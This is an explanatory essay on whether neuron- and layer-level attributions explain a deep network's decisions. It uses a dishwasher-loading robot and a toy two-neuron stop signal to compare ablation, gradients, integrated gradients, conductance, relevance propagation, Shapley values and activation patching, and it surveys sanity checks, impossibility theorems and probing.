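# Do neurons and layers explain what a deep network decides?

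## What would it mean to explain a decision by pointing to parts of a network?

A deep neural network is a program built from many simple computing units arranged in successive layers. Its settings come from training on data. Such networks write text, classify images and steer robots, but their makers often cannot say why one produced a surprising output, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses "explainability" for work on why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for work on how the system operates inside. Much interpretability research traces an output back to particular units or layers. Such a trace does not necessarily give people a reason for the decision, and a household robot is a convenient case for testing whether it does.

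A user asks a robot to take the used cups from the kitchen table and load them into the dishwasher. The user expects it to go to the table first, because the table is closer, but the robot drives to the dishwasher and opens it. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) used this scene in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* to study what explanations people want when a robot does something unexpected. One explanation is that the robot believed the dishwasher was shut and that it could not open the door with its hands full. Their robot is a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so a programmer can read that explanation directly from its memory.

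Suppose a deep network controlled the robot instead. An engineer who had recorded the network's internal numbers might answer the same "why?" with "neuron 2,760 in layer 28 was strongly active" (an invented example). Both answers could be true of the robot at the same moment, but only the belief answer is of much use to the user in the kitchen.

### How a network computes

A neuron is one computing unit of a network, and it outputs a single number. Older texts call it a node or a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

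a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and 1.5 and a bias of −2. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.8 + 1.2 − 2 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the first input drops to zero, the sum is −0.8 and the activation is zero. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, a hundred layers without the nonlinear f could compute no more than one layer.

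A layer is a group of neurons or other operations that the network applies at the same step, and the list of numbers it outputs is the layer's activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots and many of the newer robot controllers, the layers share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general equation, which for layer 28 comes to this, leaving out a rescaling step:

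h₂₈ = h₂₇ + Attn₂₈(h₂₇) + MLP₂₈(h′₂₈)

Here h₂₇ is the residual stream after layer 27. Attn is the attention operation, which moves information between positions in the input, such as from one word to another, and h′₂₈ is the stream after attention adds its output. MLP is a block of ordinary neurons. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the input plus the sum of the layers' outputs, so it is natural to ask how much of the final output came from each layer.

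Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 has one list of weights for computing its activation from the residual stream, and another that determines what the network adds back to the stream for each unit of that activation. Apart from the bias, these weights are all there is to the neuron. In the engineer's answer, "strongly active" means that the weighted sum was large for this camera image and this instruction.

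The engineer can read all of these numbers exactly, for every neuron, and can change any of them and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly and can move each atom at will. They add that researchers know every part of a network and still do not understand the system. So the problem with the neuron answer is not a lack of measurements.

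### Which part mattered, what it computes and what it stands for

Someone who points at neuron 2,760 might be answering any of three questions. The first is which part of the network mattered. Attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts, and localisation finds the parts a behaviour depends on. If the engineer sets the neuron's activation to zero and the robot now drives to the table, the neuron mattered.

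What the part computes, its causal role, is a separate question. This role is simple for the two-input neuron above. As long as its inputs stay between 0 and 1, it gives a sizeable output only when both are high, so it works roughly as a logical "and". Real cases are messier, but in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons in a language model that get from a city to its state as one step of a longer inference.

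A part also has a meaning, which is what it stands for in terms that a person uses, and the arithmetic does not determine it. If the two inputs track "the door is shut" and "the task is loading", the neuron might stand for "the dishwasher needs opening". The same neuron with the same weights could stand for something else in a spam filter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the field adopt philosophers' terms for this distinction, in which the internal part is the vehicle and what it represents is the content. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to find a vehicle and assume that one knows its content.

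In practice, these questions can have different answers. Switching off a neuron might stop the robot from reaching the dishwasher only because the wheels don't turn without it, although the neuron has nothing to do with dishwashers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the equivalent in language models, a component that is needed to produce fluent text of any kind and therefore looks important for whatever behaviour a researcher is studying. Conversely, a researcher may be able to read a fact off a layer's activations with high accuracy even though the layer's output does not depend on that fact. The robot's network may contain an accurate record of whether the dishwasher is shut that has no influence on where the robot goes.

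Neuroscientists faced this problem decades ago, when they found brain cells that respond to a tilted bar or a face and had to work out what those responses explained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces how research on image-recognition networks followed much the same path. It concludes that neither a neuron's selectivity nor its causal contribution is enough to determine how the whole computation is organised. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a working rule for attention heads, the sub-units of the attention operation. Researchers should not assign a meaning to a head until they have run interventions that test that specific meaning, even if the head is important to the behaviour and they can decode information from it and undo the damage of removing it.

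A single neuron could in principle meet every criterion. Barez and colleagues describe what such a neuron would do for the concept of blue. Its activation would be high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

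### What people accept as an explanation

Suppose the engineer does establish that neuron 2,760 caused the turn towards the dishwasher. By the account in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), that would still not be a full explanation. The paper surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations cite causes, and people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. But extracting and displaying a chain of causes, which Miller calls causal attribution, leaves the listener to work out the explanation. Miller argues that much of explainable AI stops at this step, which is often the easiest because the causes inside a program can be inspected.

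The main thing that has to be added is a contrast. People usually ask why something happened rather than something else, which Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the foil. "Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber make an exception for why-questions that people ask out of curiosity about how some fact fits into the world. But they too think that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, and a robot that drives past the cups is a clear case.

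The contrast also largely determines which causes to mention. A complete list of an event's causes would be useless to most listeners. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the eyes and wings. In the kitchen, the foil is going to the table first, and the shut door and the full hands explain why the robot's order of work is better. Saying that neuron 2,760 is "strongly active" provides no contrast, because for all the user knows, it is just as active when the robot heads for the table. The engineer could improve the explanation by looking for neurons whose activations differ between the two situations, but the result would still be a list of places in the network.

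Miller also reviews why people want explanations. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought they want a stable model of a person or thing that they can use for prediction and control. This suggests testing an explanation by whether it lets someone predict the next case. The belief answer lets the user expect the robot to go to the table first if the dishwasher is already open, or if the cups are to go in the sink. The neuron answer also supports a prediction, that the behaviour may change if the neuron is off, but only someone with access to the network can use it. An engineer repairing the robot might want exactly that, but it doesn't help predict which kitchens will make the neuron active.

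The belief answer has a weakness too, because it would sound just as good if it were false. Perhaps the network learned from recordings in which people nearly always opened the dishwasher before they touched a dish, and it reproduces that order. Full hands would then have played no part in the decision. The belief answer would be plausible, because it makes sense to a listener, but it would not be faithful, because it would not correctly describe the process that produced the decision. The next case would expose the error, because a robot that only copies the usual order may well drive to the dishwasher first even when the door is already open.

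A false explanation can still pass many such tests, because different procedures can give the same outputs on every case tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match, layer by layer, the activations the network produces over some range of inputs. An explanation that meets only the behavioural standard may be what they call a just-so story.

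Miller observes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may win a user's trust better than the true cause. Miller also suggests that a system could explain its decisions using a second, simpler model of them, and accepts that this model may only approximate the original. An approximation may be reasonable for a program that sorts pictures of insects, but with a robot moving around people, its failures are likely to come in the unusual cases where someone most needs the explanation to be right.

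### Marr's levels

The neuron answer and the belief answer also differ in the level at which they describe the robot. The standard account of such levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers rightly expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, such as using Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical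 machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register with different machinery.

Marr thought that studying the machinery alone would not lead to an explanation at the top level. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was, he wrote, "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". One has to know some aerodynamics before the shape of a feather makes sense. He still thought neurons were relevant. When people stare at a line drawing of a cube, it seems to flip between two orientations, and part of the reason must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But Marr argued that few people would be satisfied with an account that never mentioned the drawing's two sensible interpretations in three dimensions. In *Marr's Approach to Vision*, his collaborator Poggio (1981) likewise insisted that a complete explanation must cover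 all three levels, and that Marr stressed the top one because others had neglected it.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to artificial networks and puts the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. It also gives an example of an explanation at the computational level. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. The likely reason is that its training rewarded it for predicting text, and 30 appears in text more often than 29. This explanation doesn't mention neurons, yet it predicts that GPT-4 will also count more accurately when the answer is another common number than when it is a rarer neighbour.

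Low-level details can hide what a network is doing at a higher level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier analyses reached different conclusions about how such networks do this because their circuits differ, but at a more abstract level the networks share one solution.

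The dishwasher answers do not map perfectly onto Marr's levels. Neuron 2,760 belongs at the bottom, and the goal of getting the cups into the dishwasher belongs at the top. The belief that the door is shut is harder to place. It is a faithful part of the explanation only if something in the network represents whether the door is shut and the choice of route depends on that representation. This is a claim about representation and procedure, so it belongs in the middle, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi also locate explanatory faithfulness. Connecting the neuron to the reason therefore requires describing the procedure.

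The central question is whether facts at the lowest level can answer the questions people ask at the highest. Marr called the levels only loosely related and urged "extreme caution" in inferring procedures from recordings of neurons, especially before one knows what the system has to compute. Engineers can record every activation in a network and intervene on any part of it, which no neuroscientist of Marr's time could do with a brain. Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the enterprise depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the procedures by which networks generalise to new cases. The mathematics of weighted sums does not guarantee that this is true.

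## How is a decision credited to a neuron or a layer, and do the methods agree?

Suppose the robot is driving to the dishwasher and stops halfway across the kitchen. Its network contains a stop signal y, which runs from 0 (keep driving) to 1 (stop), and only two neurons feed into it:

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

The signal is the sum of the two activations, capped at 1. At the moment of the stop, h₁ was 1 and h₂ was 0.5, so the sum was 1.5 and the signal was 1. When the robot drives normally, both activations and the signal are 0. The standard methods give six different answers for how much credit each neuron should get for the stop, even though everything about this invented network is known.

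### Ablation and gradients

Ablation is the simplest method. The engineer sets one neuron to its baseline value, here zero, leaves the rest alone and measures how far the output falls:

credit of hᵢ = y(all neurons) − y(hᵢ set to its baseline)

Removing h₁ lowers the signal from 1 to 0.5. Removing h₂ leaves it at min(1, 1) = 1, so the credits are (0.5, 0). They describe what would happen if one neuron failed while the other kept working, which is useful for checking whether a single fault could keep the robot from stopping.

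Ablation needs a separate run of the network for every neuron. Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient ∂y/∂hᵢ is the rate at which y changes as hᵢ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the activation gives a credit:

credit of hᵢ = hᵢ × ∂y/∂hᵢ

The sum of 1.5 is well above the signal's cap, so a small change to either neuron doesn't change the signal. Both gradients are zero, so the credits are (0, 0). These credits correctly describe the effect of small changes but don't explain why the robot stopped, a problem called saturation.

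The method can also give too much credit. If the output were max(0, h − 1) and h were 1.1, the output would be only 0.1, but the gradient would be 1. The credit to h would then be 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, eleven times the output.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the actual values. If h′ stands for the baseline and α for the fraction of the way covered,

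credit of hᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

In the example, both neurons rise together from zero, and their sum, 1.5α, reaches the cap at α = 2/3. The gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 2/3. That gives h₁ a credit of 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 and h₂ a credit of 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. The credits add up to the whole change in the signal, which is 1. This property is called completeness.

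Researchers first used integrated gradients to credit inputs such as pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to neurons inside the network with a quantity they call conductance. The input x moves in a straight line from its baseline x′ to its actual value, and conductance measures how much of the resulting change in the output flows through each neuron j:

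conductance of hⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

The neurons' activations may not move in a straight line even when the input does. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows this by splitting the network at the chosen layer, so that the first part turns the input's path into a path for the neurons. Suppose the stop signal depends on a single input x that rises from 0 to 1, with h₁ = x and h₂ = min(0.5, x). The neurons still end at 1 and 0.5, but they rise at the same rate until x = 0.5, when their sum reaches the cap. Nothing after that affects the signal, so the conductances are (0.5, 0.5), although the final activations, the baseline and the stop signal are the same as before. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives the general result that a neuron's total conductance equals its integrated gradient along the path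 the neurons actually take.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. When they removed the filters with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 removals on average, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. They also compared several scores with the effect of removing each filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone, so in this network a filter's activation barely predicted the effect of removing it.

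The comparison behind the 0.92 favours gradient times activation, so it doesn't show that this method is best. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient. When they instead used each score to pick five filters and trained a small classifier on them, conductance did better, with an average accuracy of 69% against 57%.

### Relevance propagation and Shapley values

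Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It starts with the output's value, calls this the relevance, and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit j shares its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic rule, with wᵢⱼ for the weight from neuron i to unit j,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ hₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The stop signal has a relevance of 1 and both weights are 1. Neuron h₁ contributed 1 of the 1.5 total, so it gets 0.67 and h₂ gets 0.33. This matches integrated gradients, but only because of how the signal is written. An engineer could build the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂). With a sum of 1.5, the max term is zero and the whole output comes from the constant 1, so the same rule gives both neurons nothing. Integrated gradients would still give (0.67, 0.33). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,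 2026), a survey of methods for crediting inputs, lists implementation invariance as a formal requirement, which means that models that compute the same function should receive the same credits.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The neurons join one at a time, and a neuron's credit is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. With n neurons, and v(S) for the output when only the neurons in the set S are present,

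credit of hᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Two neurons can join in two orders. If h₁ comes first, it adds 1 and h₂ adds nothing. If h₂ comes first, it adds 0.5 and h₁ adds the remaining 0.5. Their Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.75 for h₁ and 0.25 for h₂. With 20 neurons there are already more than a million sets, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from samples.

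A method for crediting neurons must also define what it means for a neuron to be absent. The absent neuron could take a fixed reference value, a value drawn at random from other cases, or a value that usually occurs alongside those of the neurons still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two options give the same credits when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise. Neurons in a trained network are rarely independent, so the two options will usually give them different credits.

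### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a second, real run. The engineer records a run in which the robot stopped and another in which it drove on, copies one neuron's activation from one run into the other, and sees how far the output follows. The original run is the one that receives the copy, and the target run supplies it:

score = (y patched − y original) / (y target − y original)

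A score of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it moved the output all the way to the target.

Suppose both neurons were at zero in the run where the robot drove on. Copying h₁ = 0 into the stopping run lowers the signal to 0.5, for a score of (0.5 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.5. Copying h₂ = 0 gives a score of 0. These scores match the ablation credits because both neurons happen to be at zero in the driving run. In the other direction, copying h₁ = 1 into the driving run raises the signal to 1, and copying h₂ = 0.5 raises it to 0.5, so the scores are (1, 0.5).

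In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "noising" for copying activations from a corrupted run into a normal one, and "denoising" for the reverse. Noising tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two are not symmetric. In the kitchen example, h₁ is sufficient to produce the stop signal at full strength, but the signal still reaches one half without it.

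| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, or noising | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | How much of the signal would disappear without this neuron? |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do small changes in this neuron affect the signal, scaled by its activation? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | How does the signal divide if all the neurons rise together in proportion? |
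| Conductance (for the input above) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How does it divide as the input moves from baseline to actual value? |
| Relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | What share of each sum on the way to the output came from this neuron? |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | How much does this neuron add on average, over all orders of joining? |
| Denoising | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much of the signal would this neuron restore by itself? |

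### Why the credits differ

Apart from saturation, most of the disagreement comes from redundancy. Alone, h₁ produces a signal of 1 and h₂ a signal of 0.5, but together they produce 1 rather than 1.5. Half a unit of signal could have come from either neuron. Ablation credits that half unit to neither, denoising credits it to both, and Shapley values split it equally. Integrated gradients raises both neurons together until the signal reaches the cap, so each gets credit for one third less than its activation.

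Ablation can give a redundant neuron no credit at all. If both activations had been 1, ablation would have credited both neurons with zero, although together they produced the entire signal. In real networks, other parts also sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which makes it look less important than it was.

Neurons can also depend on each other. If a signal is y = h₁ × h₂ and both activations are 1, ablating either neuron removes the whole signal, so ablation gives each of them full credit, for a total of 2. Denoising gives them no credit, because restoring one leaves the product at zero while the other is still zero. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern in logic gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. The robot's stop signal is closer to an OR. An engineer who doesn't yet know what kind of circuit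 they have has good reason to run both methods.

The credit each neuron gets also depends on the baseline, and zero is an arbitrary choice. Suppose h₁ averages 0.5 during normal driving while h₂ stays at zero. With these values as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0.25, 0.25). h₁ no longer gets more credit than h₂, because half of its activation would have been there anyway. Ablation to the average gives (0, 0), since either neuron can return to its usual value without taking the sum below 1. Heimersheim and Nanda consider average values slightly more principled than zeros, but generally recommend patching in activations from a second input instead. This lets the researcher change one fact while holding the others constant, and it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states.

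Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method for crediting features makes assumptions, and that a credit means little unless the researcher reports them. The baseline in particular sets what the decision is compared with, as the foil does in an everyday explanation. "Why did it stop rather than drive as usual?" and "Why did it stop rather than receive no input at all?" are different questions, and here they produce different credits.

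### Crediting a whole layer

Suppose h₁ and h₂ make up an entire layer. Ablating the layer takes the signal from 1 to 0, so the layer's credit is 1, but the credits from ablating each neuron separately add up to only 0.5. Denoising the layer also gives a credit of 1, but the credits from denoising each neuron separately add up to 1.5. An engineer who ranked layers by summing their neurons' credits could therefore underrate or overrate a layer.

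Integrated gradients, conductance and Shapley values avoid this because their credits add up to the full change in the output by construction. But in a network where all information passes through each layer in turn, the conductances in every layer have that same total, so they cannot show that one layer mattered more than another. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each layer, so the totals for the layers' own outputs can differ.

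In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of restoring the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. They suggest that a group of layers may perform a step that none could perform alone, or that restoring them together stops corrupted information from entering in between. In either case, a peak from joint patching is evidence about the whole window rather than its middle layer.

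### How much the settings of patching matter

Patching requires a second input, and the result can depend on how that input is made. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, the model had to complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had added random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name, and had found that restoring MLP layers in the early middle of the network brought back the right answer. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in another name, such as the Colosseum, on 145 pairs of prompts. The effect of restoring MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped names. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together.

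They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, and offer tentative evidence. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name that should come next. In normal sentences, those heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. When the researchers swapped the name instead, the copying mechanism still worked, but with the roles of the names reversed.

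The result also depends on whether researchers track the probability of the right answer or the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the right and wrong answers. With swapped names, the last token of the landmark's name looked 4.33 times as important as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide a part that works against the right answer. In the John-and-Mary task, the probability of the right name was already about 0.03 after corruption, so restoring a harmful head could barely lower it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped names and logit differences, though their experiments covered only language models of up to six billion parameters.

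Even with those settings fixed, the result depends on which word changes. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, whereas corrupting the first two names revealed all three under almost every variant. A patch can only locate parts that handle the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with one about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, and comparing it with the same prompt in Italian locates the parts that store the language. The engineer would have to choose the robot's second kitchen scene with equal care.

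### Shortcuts, and how well they match

Patching every neuron in a large network is expensive, because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models, gives a version for connections between components. For a single neuron, the estimate comes to this:

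estimated effect = (activation in target run − activation in original run) × gradient in original run

For the stop signal, the method's accuracy depends on which run it starts from. If it starts from the run in which the robot drove on, both gradients are 1 and the estimates, 1 and 0.5, are exactly right. Both gradients are zero if it starts from the run in which the robot stopped, so it misses h₁'s effect entirely.

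A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient with the coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues developed the same idea independently and implement it by holding parts of each nonlinear operation fixed at their current values. For the stop signal, the cap currently shrinks the sum to two thirds of its size. Treating that factor as a constant would give (0.67, 0.33) from a single gradient.

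One test compared a relevance-based method with integrated gradients on a task in which Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model, had to choose a verb form that agreed with its subject. The test kept the neurons with the most credit, set the others to their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. The relevance-based method did better in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Keeping about 200 of the neurons it credited most was enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that the method can find a sufficient set of neurons, but the test does not check whether it divides the credit correctly among them.

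Predicting when a shortcut will fail is harder. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in transformers, was one suspected cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without it and found attribution patching about as accurate in both. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. But a correction based only on curvature at the original point could not fix the shortcut's failure on the stop signal, which is completely flat around its current value.

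How well estimated patching effects match actual ones can depend on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the estimate for one type of change, which the paper calls directional perturbations, was the largest positive effect of any type, but actual patching gave a negative effect. For the other types, the estimates increasingly understated the effects in later layers. An engineer would have to check the estimates against actual patching on the particular robot before relying on them.

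Methods that credit a decision to inputs agree no better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

### Do the credits depend on the network at all?

We don't know the correct answer for a real network, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a weaker requirement than correctness. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and the paper checked whether the maps depended on what the classifier had learned. One test replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Another compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels,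 which it could only memorise.

Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no learning. They looked convincing because edges tend to outline the object in the picture.

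Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the sizes of the credits stayed correlated with the originals. But when the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that a person looking at the picture could easily miss.

Later work has weakened the test as a way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a version with specially designed tasks. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that maps of pure random noise score extremely well on the usual similarity measure, so the measure rewards noisy methods. They also showed that randomising the top layers preserves much of the network's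 behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot make it relevant, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

Binder and colleagues still accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the network has learned. A map that never changes cannot help anyone debug a particular network, so the original warning about judging maps by eye still applies. But the test cannot prove that a method that fails is insensitive to the weights, or that one that passes is informative.

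### What credits cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's credit at least indicates how the output would respond if that feature changed. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

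The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most methods give the right answer for them.

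Now suppose someone has to decide between two claims about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output", from the credit alone. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and the sensitivity the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

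which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof works because, for any credit and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. This is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the credit as the output minus its baseline value, so one can bend the function between the two points and produce any credit at all without touching its behaviour near the current value.

The theorem is about input features, but the same reasoning applies to a layer's neurons, because the part of the network after that layer is a function of them, provided that part is rich enough. In the stop signal example, which is a mild case, integrated gradients credits h₁ with 0.67, yet lowering h₁ from 1 to 0.9 would change nothing.

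Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case theorem matters for networks produced by training. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether credits could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

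They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to a feature, with no false alarms. An engineer with full access to the robot's network can test a neuron the same way, so the theorem is mainly an argument against relying on the credit score alone.

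Since then, some researchers have questioned the requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and builds its credits up from very simple functions whose explanation is uncontroversial. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, which here means ranking every feature without ties. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to another. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

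A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data and models built from decision trees. This instability matters less to someone explaining one robot, whose network stays fixed, than to a manufacturer making a general claim about all the robots it trains.

Even if every method gave h₁ two thirds of the credit for the stop, we still wouldn't know what h₁ detects. It might be a person in the robot's path or a low battery, and the credits could be the same in both cases.

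## Does finding where a computation happens show what it does?

To find out what h₁ detects, the engineer could record its activation in many kitchen scenes and see whether it rises when a person steps in front of the robot. Even if it does, h₁ could be tracking the battery instead, because people may mostly come into this kitchen in the evening, when the battery is low.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu and colleagues, separates several claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a researcher can decode some information from a part of the network. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information. A still stronger claim is that the part has a particular causal role, and the strongest describes how the roles of several parts fit together in a mechanism.

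### From decoding to mechanism

Researchers usually look for decodable information in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. But Hu and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues in which a probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

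To find out whether the robot's network uses information a probe has found, such as the colour of the cups, the engineer would have to change that information inside the network and see whether anything later changes with it.

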